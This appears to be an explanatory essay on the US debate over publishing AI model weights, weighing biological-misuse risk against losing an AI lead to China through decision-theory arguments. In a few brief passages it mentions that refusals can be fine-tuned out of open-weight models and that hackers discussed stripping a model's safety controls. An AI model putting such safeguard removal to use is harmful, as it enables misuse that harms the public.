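# Biological catastrophe or a lost AI lead: two opposed arguments from asymmetric loss

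## What is an asymmetric-loss argument, and why are there two?

A company that trains an advanced AI model can keep it on its own servers and let customers send in questions, or it can publish the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Suppose the model is very useful to programmers and scientists, but the company's testers cannot rule out that it would also help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the company's advisers want to withhold the weights. They argue that publishing a dangerous model could contribute to a pandemic that kills millions, while withholding a harmless one would mean losing some progress. Other advisers want to publish. They argue that American hesitation lets China take the lead in AI, and that a country that falls behind may never catch up, which would be worse than the misuse of one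 model.

An asymmetric-loss argument is the claim that one kind of mistake is so much worse than the opposite mistake that policy should guard against the worse one, even if it is less likely. People who favor caution make the biological-catastrophe argument. People who favor speed or openness make the lost-lead argument, which is that too much caution could give a rival state, usually China, lasting superiority in AI. Both arguments recur in the American debate of 2025 and 2026, including a public quarrel in July 2026 over restrictions on models with published weights.

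### Why the less likely mistake can decide the matter

A smoke alarm can go wrong by sounding when someone burns toast or by staying silent during a fire. In an invented example, alarms across a town sound 1,000 times at night, and one of those times there is a fire. Getting up to check costs a household $10 in lost sleep, and sleeping through a fire costs $100,000. If everyone always gets up, the town loses $10,000, nearly all of it to false alarms. If everyone always stays in bed, they are right 999 times out of 1,000, but the town loses $100,000.

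The same calculation explains why panic and fever so often seem excessive. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) imagines someone who hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Running at that threshold is sensible even though there is no lion 99 times out of 100.

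The result depends on the response taking little effort and doing little harm. In an operating theatre, a false alarm could kill a patient if staff moved her during surgery. The result also depends on the response working. An earlier and more general version of the rule, in Nesse's *What's Your Law?* (2004), counts only the harm that a defence prevents as its benefit, so running from a lion that will catch you anyway is worth very little. Nesse likens the reasoning to a less grand form of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and what one gives up is finite.

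People do not seem to distinguish the two kinds of error very well. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) measured how much laboratory subjects would pay for warning signals with different rates of false alarms and missed dangers. The subjects' offers responded to signal quality less than theory predicted, and a rule of thumb that treats both errors alike fitted the offers best. A laboratory game differs greatly from AI policy, but the result is a reason to state both errors explicitly.

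### Two tables that do not match

For the biological-catastrophe argument, the company chooses a row and the facts about the model settle the column.

| | The model would give real help towards a biological weapon | The model would give no such help |
|---|---|---|
| **The company withholds the weights** | Correct: an attack becomes less likely | Too much caution: some delay |
| **The company publishes the weights** | Too little caution: possibly millions of deaths | Correct: everyone gains a useful tool |

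The company does not know which column it is in. Testing helps because better information reduces false alarms without adding missed dangers. However, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal a dangerous system but cannot establish that a system is safe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty for governments, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. When a false alarm means "some delay" and a missed danger means millions of deaths, the smoke-alarm reasoning favours withholding even if the probability of danger is fairly low.

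Supporters of the lost-lead argument start from a different uncertainty, which is whether the American lead could survive the caution.

| | Caution would cost the United States its AI lead | The lead would survive the caution |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | Too much caution: a lost contest between states | Correct: less misuse, at little cost |
| **The United States presses ahead** | Correct: the lead survives, with some misuse | Too little caution: some avoidable misuse |

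The two tables list different losses for the same mistakes. In the biological table, too much caution causes a few months' delay, while too little risks millions of lives. In the other table, too much caution means losing a contest between states and letting a dictatorship dominate the century, while too little allows some misuse. People using one table therefore see those using the other as reckless, even though both groups reason correctly from their own table.

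The columns also differ. Whether a model is dangerous and whether the lead is fragile are separate facts, so there are four possible situations. If the model is dangerous and the lead is secure, withholding the model does little harm. If the model is harmless and the lead is fragile, there is no biological reason to withhold it. The arguments conflict only when the model is dangerous and withholding it would lose the lead. Someone who denies either fact has an easy decision, which may be why so much of the dispute is about the facts.

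An "AI lead" can mean more capable models, more computing power, wider adoption across the economy or stronger military use, and a country can be ahead in one of these and behind in another. The companies that signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) mostly mean adoption, which is probably not what a general would mean. They want AI in factories, hospitals and farms, and say that a single frontier model will not determine who leads.

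### Why publishing weights is a special kind of decision

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a closed model to a helper whose company controls your dealings with it, and an open-weight model to a helper you can take home. Newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers publish the weights without the training data or code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

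There are many intermediate arrangements, such as letting customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the file. For safety, the important distinction is whether people can download the model. Until they do, as Zhang points out, a developer can update its filters, cut off a customer, watch for patterns of abuse or shut down the service. Afterwards, it can do none of this to the copies other people hold, and a user with some skill can fine-tune away the model's refusals. Licences do not restore this control. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite the allegation that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

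A developer cannot take the weights back either. Sites that host models can delete them, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, but anyone who saved a copy can keep it or put it up elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The companies behind the letter also admit that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

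Irreversibility strengthens the cautious side's case, because a company that waits can still publish next year, while a company that publishes cannot undo it. The other side replies that losing a lead can be irreversible too. If a rival used a few months' delay to gain a decisive advantage, large enough to impose its will on all other states, the option to publish next year would be worth little. So each side believes that the mistake it fears is permanent and that the opposite mistake can be corrected.

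The columns of the biological table should also be defined in terms of uplift, which is more precise than "dangerous". Uplift is how much more able a person is to carry out a harmful task with an AI model than with other available means. A model provides almost no uplift by reciting a page that any library holds, but it may provide a lot if it gathers scattered information, spots the error in a failed experiment and explains the fix to a beginner, even if no single fact was secret. Jasper Götting of the non-profit SecureBio made a similar point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, contrasting a ready synthesis with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

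Uplift also varies with the person. A trained virologist may learn little from a model that greatly helps a novice, and even a novice who learns a great deal may fail without money or a laboratory. Zhang therefore wants developers to specify the imagined attacker's prior knowledge, equipment, funds and available time before they test. Without those details, the result is hard to count as evidence for either side.

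### Openness, speed and rivalry

People who use the lost-lead argument often treat three separate positions as one: that developers should publish weights, that AI development should go faster, and that the United States should beat China. In practice, people hold them in different combinations.

The investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued about this in public in March 2024. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reported that Khosla opposed any slowing of the most advanced AI because "enemy nation states are orders of magnitude bigger danger in my view", which is the lost-lead argument. But he was arguing against open release, and he asked Andreessen whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Andreessen wanted large companies, small companies and open-source communities to be free to pursue AI,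 and he had long defended openness as a protection against control by a few firms and government agencies. Two years later, Fortune (2026) reported that Khosla was still concerned about Chinese progress.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, holds both fears. In a post of July 2026, he named as his primary concern that authoritarian governments might build stronger AI than the United States and gain permanent military superiority. His second concern was biological and cyber misuse, together with models that do not behave as their makers intend. To address the first, he wants to deny China powerful chips and stop its companies from training models on the outputs of American ones. These measures would protect an American lead by slowing China, without requiring America to go faster. He considers the publication of weights by Chinese developers irrelevant to his first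 concern, because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret for its army. He opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

People can also support openness without wanting America to win. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.AI, a Chinese developer. They see open weights as a way to spread the technology beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories, which they count as a benefit, but they want developers to apply stricter tests before an open release than before a closed one. Similarly, a patient with an incurable disease may want AI research to move as fast as possible without caring which country's company finds the cure or whether it publishes anything.

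A reason for one position can count against another. Chinese developers can also download published weights, so an open release may widen the adoption of American models while narrowing the American lead in capability. Anyone who defends open release as a way to beat China has to explain why the benefit of wider adoption outweighs the help it gives China.

### What the two sides would have to estimate

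The tables for both arguments rest on the same three quantities: how bad the outcome would be, how likely it is, and how much a given policy would change that likelihood. The third is the policy's marginal effect, which is distinct from the total probability of the outcome. A formula can combine the three to compare the two risks.

This difference is easy to overlook in an argument about catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an engineered pandemic over ten years is 3% if the company publishes the weights and 2.9% if it does not. Withholding them then lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, not by the whole 3%, however bad the pandemic would be. The same applies to the lost-lead argument. If China has a 20% chance of overtaking the United States when American companies spend two extra months on biological tests, and a 19.9% chance when they do not,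 the tests add only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk.

Uplift and marginal effect are related but different. A model may give a novice a great deal of uplift, yet publishing it may barely change the probability of an attack because an equally capable model is already free to download. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. They warn that assessing releases this way can miss a large rise in total risk, because a long series of releases can each add only a little.

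There is also more than one policy whose effects need estimating. A safeguard is any measure meant to lower biological risk, and withholding weights is the bluntest. A developer can also test a model before release or filter dangerous biology out of its training data, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders. Each safeguard has its own marginal effect on the chance of a pandemic and a separate one on the AI lead, and the form of either argument gives no way to infer the size of one effect from the size of the other.

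## How does the argument from losing to China run, and who makes it?

Few of the people who make the lost-lead argument set out every step of it. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Leadership in AI will decide which country has military and political power.
2. Chinese leadership would be catastrophic, permanent or both.
3. Caution slows the United States more than it slows China.
4. Slowing down does more harm than caution prevents.

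Anyone who accepts all four should want the United States to err towards speed. But a policy's marginal effect matters too, however enormous the stakes, so someone who dreads Chinese supremacy can still support two weeks of biological testing.

The argument also requires the American lead to be small, which premise 3 does not state. If the lead were large, caution could slow America more than China and still leave America ahead.

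### What would America lose?

Advocates mean different things by losing, and the policy they should favour depends on which they mean.

The frontier version of the argument concerns the most capable models. Its proponents fear that Chinese developers, or the Chinese army, will build better models than any American company has and use them for weapons, espionage or surveillance. This is a reason to train models quickly, but hardly a reason to publish their weights, because Chinese laboratories can download them too.

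The adoption version of the argument is about whose models the world uses. If factories, hospitals and ministries around the world run on Chinese AI, Chinese companies earn the revenue and the Chinese government may gain influence over systems that other countries depend on. Because free models spread easily, this version is a reason to release models openly. It also makes a gap of a few months between the best American and Chinese models less important.

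The redirection version is the more modest claim that restricting an American model sends its users to a Chinese one. People can accept this without thinking Chinese leadership would be a catastrophe. If a programmer in Nairobi can download an equally good Chinese model the same afternoon, the restriction loses an American company a customer and makes nobody safer. This is an example of replacement, in which someone else soon supplies the capability that one developer withholds.

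"Slowing the United States" therefore also has more than one meaning. A developer that withholds a finished model's weights can still train the next one, so the United States could lose users abroad without losing any capability.

### The argument from 2023 to 2026

The investor Marc Andreessen made the argument bluntly in June 2023, in an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, described the essay as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Most of it dismisses other people's fears about AI, but Andreessen concedes that AI will help bad people do bad things, such as make a biological weapon. He answers that making one is already a crime, which the authorities should prevent or prosecute, and that governments and companies should use AI for biological defence. He thinks the greatest risk is that China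 achieves global dominance in AI. He expects the Communist Party to use AI to control its own population and then to export that system through 5G networks, foreign loans and consumer apps. He wants Western AI to dominate everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself", and he wants no regulatory barriers to open source.

The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, asked who would carry out the biological defence, since governments normally do this and Andreessen spends much of the essay objecting to government interference. Andreessen argues that nobody can stop AI from spreading because it is only mathematics and code, and he compares it to air. If so, it is hard to see how one country could dominate it. He might reply that dominance comes from networks, loans and apps rather than secret knowledge, but that is the adoption version of the argument, and a Chinese lead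 in adoption would not by itself give China better weapons.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a different argument in July 2024, when his company was publishing its Llama models. Some people feared that open release would hand the best American models to China. Zuckerberg replied, as Time reported, that closing them would not work and would "only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies". He argued that Chinese spies are skilled and that most technology companies protect their weights too poorly to keep them out. If every model were closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have the leading ones, while startups and universities would not. This supports premise 3, because it implies that caution would hold back Americans but not the Chinese state. The argument depends on the thefts succeeding, so it would be much weaker if companies learned to protect their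 weights.

In 2025 the argument became government policy. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025). He said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *Read*). He also said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies, spies and surveillance (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He did not weigh the burden of regulation against the harm it might prevent in any of these remarks. The R Street Institute welcomed the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation (*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*).

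President Trump launched his AI Action Plan that July, combining support for open-source AI with rivalry with China. Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares* quoted him as saying that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. The word "race" makes premise 2 seem obvious without any argument, because a race ends and the loser cannot run it again. A country that falls behind in a technology can often catch up.

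### Redirection: R Street's case

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, made the fullest case for redirection in *Model Panic*. Its main example is a Commerce Department order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market worldwide for 18 days from 12 June 2026. On 13 June the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that R Street put within one percentage point of the leading American models at roughly a fifth of the cost. Zhipu's founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction of certain frontier models. R Street expects developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi to conclude that they should not build a business on a model that Washington can switch off.

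R Street also doubts that restricting access to a model keeps other people from getting similar capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, which is good at finding software flaws, to a small group of organisations. R Street reports that within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle had achieved comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel.

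The conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Zhipu must have finished most of its work on GLM 5.2 before the American order, so the order could have helped the model gain users but did not lead to its creation. R Street does not say how many users switched. It is also easier to find flaws in software where Mythos had already found them than in software nobody has checked. The examples all concern hacking and may not apply to biology, because a hacker can test an exploit within minutes, while a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and time.

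R Street also reports that within weeks of GLM 5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to strip out its safety controls, which suggests that openness has risks too. R Street notes that Beijing may restrict foreign access to China's best models. It treats this as a further reason for America to publish, because American open models might then be the only ones that neither government controlled. But such restrictions would weaken the redirection argument, because users whom Washington turned away would have fewer Chinese models to turn to.

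### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg came closest to stating the whole argument in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He published it on 10 August 2026, the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models that can run on a laptop (Nolan, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, 2026). He writes that the countries leading in AI will help determine how far democratic values, prosperity and security prevail, and that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. He says falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting national security problem than any specific issue that comes up while developing it.

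That last claim compares two outcomes, but premise 4 requires comparing how much a month's delay raises the chance of falling behind with how much a month's testing lowers the chance of a disaster. Zuckerberg estimates neither. In late July he had also objected to government reviews of new models, saying that 30 or 60 days is "quite a meaningful amount of time" in so fast a field (Quartz, 2026). That may be true, but it concerns only the drawback of a review.

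Zuckerberg's description of the industry makes a permanent loss harder to believe. He says competitors copy innovations within months, which is why even a two-month advantage is so valuable. But if copying is that quick, an American company that lost its lead through a month's delay could presumably catch up by copying too. The loss would last only if something stopped the company from catching up. Zuckerberg describes such a mechanism when he discusses AI systems that improve themselves. A system that learned to get a hundred times as much intelligence from each unit of power might outmatch everyone else's systems combined. However, he presents this as a danger from a single dominant AI and does not use it in his passage on China.

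Zuckerberg fears centralisation more than he fears China. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that it worries him more than any of the specific risks other people raise. He thinks many people and companies with powerful AI will keep one another in check, so he would favour wide access even without a foreign rival. He also makes an exception on speed. He writes that if American laboratories extended their lead by more than a few months, taking more time over new risks might lead to safer solutions.

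On biological risk he recommends humility, because few precedents show how likely an attack is. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious problems. He wants tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of treatments, and he would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. People who make the biological-catastrophe argument would answer that the first harmful example might be the catastrophe.

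The table sorts these statements by premise. "Assumed" means that the advocate's case needs the premise, or leans on it, without stating it.

| | AI leadership decides power | Chinese leadership would be catastrophic or permanent | Caution slows America more | Slowing does more harm than caution prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Andreessen, 2023** | Assumed | Catastrophic: stated. Permanent: not stated | Assumed | Assumed, from ranking China as the greatest risk |
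| **Zuckerberg, 2024** | Assumed | Assumed | Stated: China can steal closed models | Assumed |
| **Vance, 2025** | Stated in part: AI strengthens armies and surveillance | Assumed | Stated in part: regulation could cripple the industry | Assumed |
| **R Street, 2026** | Assumed | Not needed | Stated: users move to Chinese models | Stated in part: restriction prevents little |
| **Zuckerberg, 2026** | Stated | "Longer term", but not permanent | Stated: a month could matter | Nearly stated, as a ranking of outcomes |

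### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reported that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building it by distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The day after the release, President Xi Jinping presented China as the champion of openness at a conference in Shanghai and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. Xi was competing for the same foreign users that believers in the adoption version of the argument want America to win.

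Reports then appeared that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the aims were to prevent a crippling cyber incident and to preserve the American lead. The proposal was therefore based partly on the fear of losing to China, which others gave as their reason for opposing restrictions.

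On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in his first post on X. It launched with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI stayed out at first but signed over the weekend, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic did not sign. Critics including the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business, and Dario Amodei published a reply on 27 July.

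### What the companies signed

A possible ban on Chinese models prompted the letter, but it does not contain the word "China" or any mention of biology. The companies come closest to describing a foreign rival when they warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

The companies' case is mainly economic. Startups, universities and established businesses could adapt a strong model without paying to train one. Customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. More developers would compete, and prices would fall. None of these benefits depends on America having a rival. The companies want to extend American technological leadership, but they expect it to come from the spread of AI through the economy, so their letter supports the adoption version of the argument and gives little support to the fear of a superior Chinese military model.

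The letter's security argument is about hacking. The companies write that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably strong models to detect and rehearse attacks. Many independent teams can then find and repair weaknesses, whereas a few closed models would be single points of failure. This is plausible for software, because a defender who finds a flaw can often send out a fix quickly, but the companies do not claim that the same is true of a biological virus.

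A reader could accept the whole letter and still reject the lost-lead argument, because the signatories do not claim that Chinese leadership would be catastrophic or permanent, and they do not compare the harm of restriction with the harm of a biological attack. Huang would also be an odd person to cite as fearing China, since, as Lichtenberg points out, he had recently called Chinese open models "excellent".

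### Amodei's reply

Amodei fears authoritarian superiority more than biological and cyber misuse, which is the order the lost-lead argument requires. To support the first fear, Anthropic's statement cites Vance's warning in Paris and a 2026 American intelligence assessment, which found that progress by other powers was challenging the United States' economic competitiveness and national security advantages. So Amodei accepts premises 1 and 2, and his premise 2 is stronger than Andreessen's or Zuckerberg's because he says outright that the loss could be permanent.

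He still rejects a ban on what American businesses may download, because he thinks it would address neither fear. The ban would not affect a secret military model, and it would probably not apply to terrorists, since it covers only legitimate American businesses. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei's alternatives would protect the lead by slowing China and reduce misuse by testing models, so they avoid a choice between safety and the lead. He speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models built by startups and universities. If China tested its models too, caution would slow both countries and premise 3 would fail. Amodei says testing must be global to be effective, and he thinks Beijing might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons, but he offers no sign of Chinese consent. If China refused, he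 would have to rely on the chip controls to leave enough time for American tests.

He disagrees with less of the letter than the quarrel suggested. He agrees that open weights widen access, help competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He objects to the assumptions that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, worries particularly that attackers may have the advantage in biology, and wants tests to settle the matter.

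The day after his statement, Amodei's name appeared on another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, along with those of more than 1,300 other employees of leading AI companies. According to Willison's summary, the letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei was thus asking for the means to slow down, even though he most fears permanent Chinese superiority. The catastrophe someone fears most does not reveal which policy they support. In July 2026, some people who feared China wanted a ban and others opposed one, while Huang opposed a ban and admired Chinese models.

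### Who stands to gain?

Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Forlini notes it may need new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic try to rely on it less, partly by designing their own chips. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, so cheap ones lower its costs. Its president told Forlini that Chinese models would put welcome pressure on prices. OpenAI mostly sells access to closed models, but Forlini suggests it may not want officials deciding which models a company can offer.

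Zuckerberg's proposals reflect Meta's interests unusually clearly. He wants fewer restrictions on training data and legal protection for distillation, both of which would make Meta's own models easier to build. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop proprietary models. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he was a longtime member of Meta's board, as Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* (2024) noted. Meta's and Andreessen Horowitz's signatures on the July letter are therefore not independent of each other.

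Anthropic has commercial interests on the other side, because it sells access to closed models that compete with cheap open-weight ones. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he denies that this was ever his aim. A crackdown on distillation would make Anthropic's models harder to imitate, and Ars Technica reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had lobbied the government for help against distillation. Mandatory testing could also favour large companies that already have safety teams, although an exemption for less capable models would reduce that effect.

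These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims against other evidence, but they do not show that any claim is false. If Nvidia would have signed the letter whether or not open models help defenders, its signature is not evidence either way.

Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Amodei opposed a ban that would have shielded his company. Meta had declined to release the weights of its model Muse Spark earlier in 2026, citing safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Both examples are imperfect, because Amodei was under public pressure when he wrote and a company can have commercial reasons for keeping a model to itself. Usage records from before and after the June suspension would be better evidence on redirection than anyone's motives, because they could show whether Anthropic's customers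 switched to Chinese models, switched to other American ones or waited.

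## Do two opposed claims of catastrophe cancel out?

Each side in the AI debate can describe a disaster that the other side's policy might cause. If the possibility of a disaster were enough to justify a policy, both arguments would succeed and recommend opposite policies. The philosopher Neil Manson addressed this problem in environmental policy in "Formulating the Precautionary Principle" (2002). He concluded that a possible catastrophe cannot by itself oblige anyone to adopt a remedy, because the remedy might also lead to one.

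The precautionary principle is roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, trace its first major appearance in a treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea used it to regulate pollutants. Many versions have followed, and Manson found the same three parts in all of them. The damage condition describes the harm an activity might cause. The knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. The remedy is the response, which can range from funding research to imposing a ban.

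Manson's "catastrophe principle" is the version of the precautionary principle that requires the least knowledge about whether an activity will cause harm. It applies when the harm would be catastrophic and the activity could conceivably cause it. Both AI arguments easily fit this form.

| | Biological-catastrophe argument | Lost-lead argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity** | Publishing a capable model's weights | Restricting or delaying American models |
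| **Damage** | A pandemic that kills millions | Lasting Chinese superiority |
| **Knowledge** | It could happen | It could happen |
| **Remedy** | Withhold the weights | Publish them, or go faster |

Most people in the AI debate offer some evidence, but they come close to relying on possibility alone when they say that the stakes are too high for the exact probability to matter.

### Pascal's wager and the other gods

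Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle copies an old objection to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that people should believe in God out of self-interest, even if the evidence is poor. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* sets out the choice in a table much like this one.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
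| **Believe** | Infinite happiness | An ordinary life |
| **Do not believe** | An ordinary life | An ordinary life |

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. Someone who thinks there is one chance in a billion that God exists should therefore believe, because the expected value of belief is infinite and that of disbelief is finite.

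The French philosopher Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason the same way. If there might be a god who saves only Muslims, Islam has infinite expected value too. With only these two possibilities, an atheist still does worse than either believer. But there might also be a god who saves only people who did not believe in any god. Such a god seems unlikely, but the wager requires only a probability above zero. Atheism therefore has infinite expected value as well, and the wager no longer gives a reason to prefer any choice. This is the many-gods objection. The philosopher Alan Hájek, whom Rendall (2017) quotes in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, extends the difficulty to everyday choices. If you ignore the wager and have a hamburger, there is some chance that you will end up believing in God anyway, so having the hamburger also has infinite expected value.

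Manson applied the objection to environmental policy. If burning fossil fuels might devastate the planet, the catastrophe principle requires people to burn much less. But in Manson's example, the cuts could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring to power militarist governments that could fight a nuclear war. The principle therefore forbids both burning the fuel and cutting back. *Pascal and decision theory* (2003), a chapter by the social theorist Jon Elster, contains a similar story in which economic collapse leads to nuclear war, then a nuclear winter and human extinction.

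Adding an exception for remedies that could themselves be catastrophic doesn't fix the principle, as jzhao.xyz's *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay on Manson's article, explains. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to condemn an activity, it is also enough to condemn every remedy, because nobody can rule out that a remedy will end in disaster. The exception would always apply, so the principle would never recommend anything.

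### The objection works in both directions

If someone argues that any chance of an engineered pandemic justifies withholding a model's weights, an opponent can answer that withholding them might also be catastrophic. Customers could turn to Chinese models, Chinese laboratories could use the revenue to overtake American ones, and the Chinese army could end up with weapons that no other country can resist. The opponent could even argue that withholding the weights risks a pandemic too, because a scientist who would have used the model to design a vaccine might not have the model when a natural virus appeared.

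Publishing the weights might lead to a pandemic. It might also lead to Chinese dominance, because Chinese laboratories could download the model and learn from it. So the argument that any chance of Chinese dominance justifies release fails for the same reason as the argument that any chance of a pandemic justifies restriction.

The many-gods objection defeats only arguments that rest on the mere possibility of catastrophe. It does not answer an argument backed by evidence that a particular model would help people make biological weapons, or that a particular delay would let China take the lead in AI.

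### Why two catastrophes rarely balance

Duncan thinks that even against Pascal the objection fails in its usual form, which he calls "ambitious". He imagines an urn with a million marbles, one white and the rest black. A ticket called Safe Bet pays a million dollars if someone draws a black marble, and a ticket called Long Shot pays the same for the white one. Everyone would choose Safe Bet. If the prize is infinite happiness instead, both tickets have the same infinite expected value, but it would be absurd to be indifferent between them. Duncan therefore gives the prize an enormous but finite value. Probabilities then affect the expected value again, so the god who saves atheists cancels out the Christian god only if the two are equally likely.

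The losses in the AI debate are finite, as Rendall argues about climate change. Human extinction would be far worse than any disaster in recorded history, but it would still be a finite loss, so it matters which policy makes extinction more likely. Either cutting or increasing emissions might impoverish the world permanently, but increasing them is much more likely to do so.

Two finite catastrophes cancel out only if the probability multiplied by the loss is the same for both. In a hypothetical example, one policy adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people, and the opposite policy adds the same chance of a disaster that would kill 1 million. The first policy causes 10,000 expected deaths and the second causes 1,000, so the first is ten times as dangerous even though both risk a catastrophe. The loss of an AI lead is harder to express in deaths, but the same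 condition applies, and the two products are very unlikely to be equal.

Rendall also criticises the habit of deciding which expert is probably right and then following that expert's advice. He adapts an example about fire insurance from the economist Martin Weitzman. A policy costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 if your house burned down. One adviser puts the chance of a fire at one in 10,000 and another puts it at one in 1,000. You are 60% confident that the first adviser is right. On her estimate alone, the policy is worth $50 a year, so you would not buy it. Once you give the second adviser's estimate its 40% weight, the policy is worth about $230 a year, so you should buy it.

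A person can think that biologists are probably too worried about AI and still have good reason to support tests, or think that China will probably not overtake the United States and still have good reason to protect the lead. Both precautions work like insurance, except that each side believes the other's precaution makes a different disaster more likely. The downside of a precaution therefore includes that risk as well as the money and time it takes.

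### Which remote possibilities can people ignore?

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) examines a puzzle that resembles Pascal's wager but involves only finite rewards. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something better. Pascal does not believe him, so the mugger claims magical powers and keeps raising the reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep his word, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

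Hiller and Hasan continue the story with a stranger who asks Pascal what might happen if he refuses. Some other magician might give him the same reward for keeping his wallet. This is outlandish, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's promise, so the two possibilities cancel out and he keeps his money. The mugger's trick was to draw attention only to remote possibilities that favored handing over the wallet. This "many-muggers" reply is a version of the many-gods objection, but Hiller and Hasan use it more selectively.

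They think people may ignore a possibility, however improbable, only when an equally probable and equally valuable one offsets it. Driving a car has a slight chance of making the world worse by adding to climate change and an even slighter chance of making it better, so the driver should count the difference. Similarly, there is a tiny chance that the mugger might knock Pascal out at any given instant, but walking away reduces that chance for every instant, and nothing offsets the reduction.

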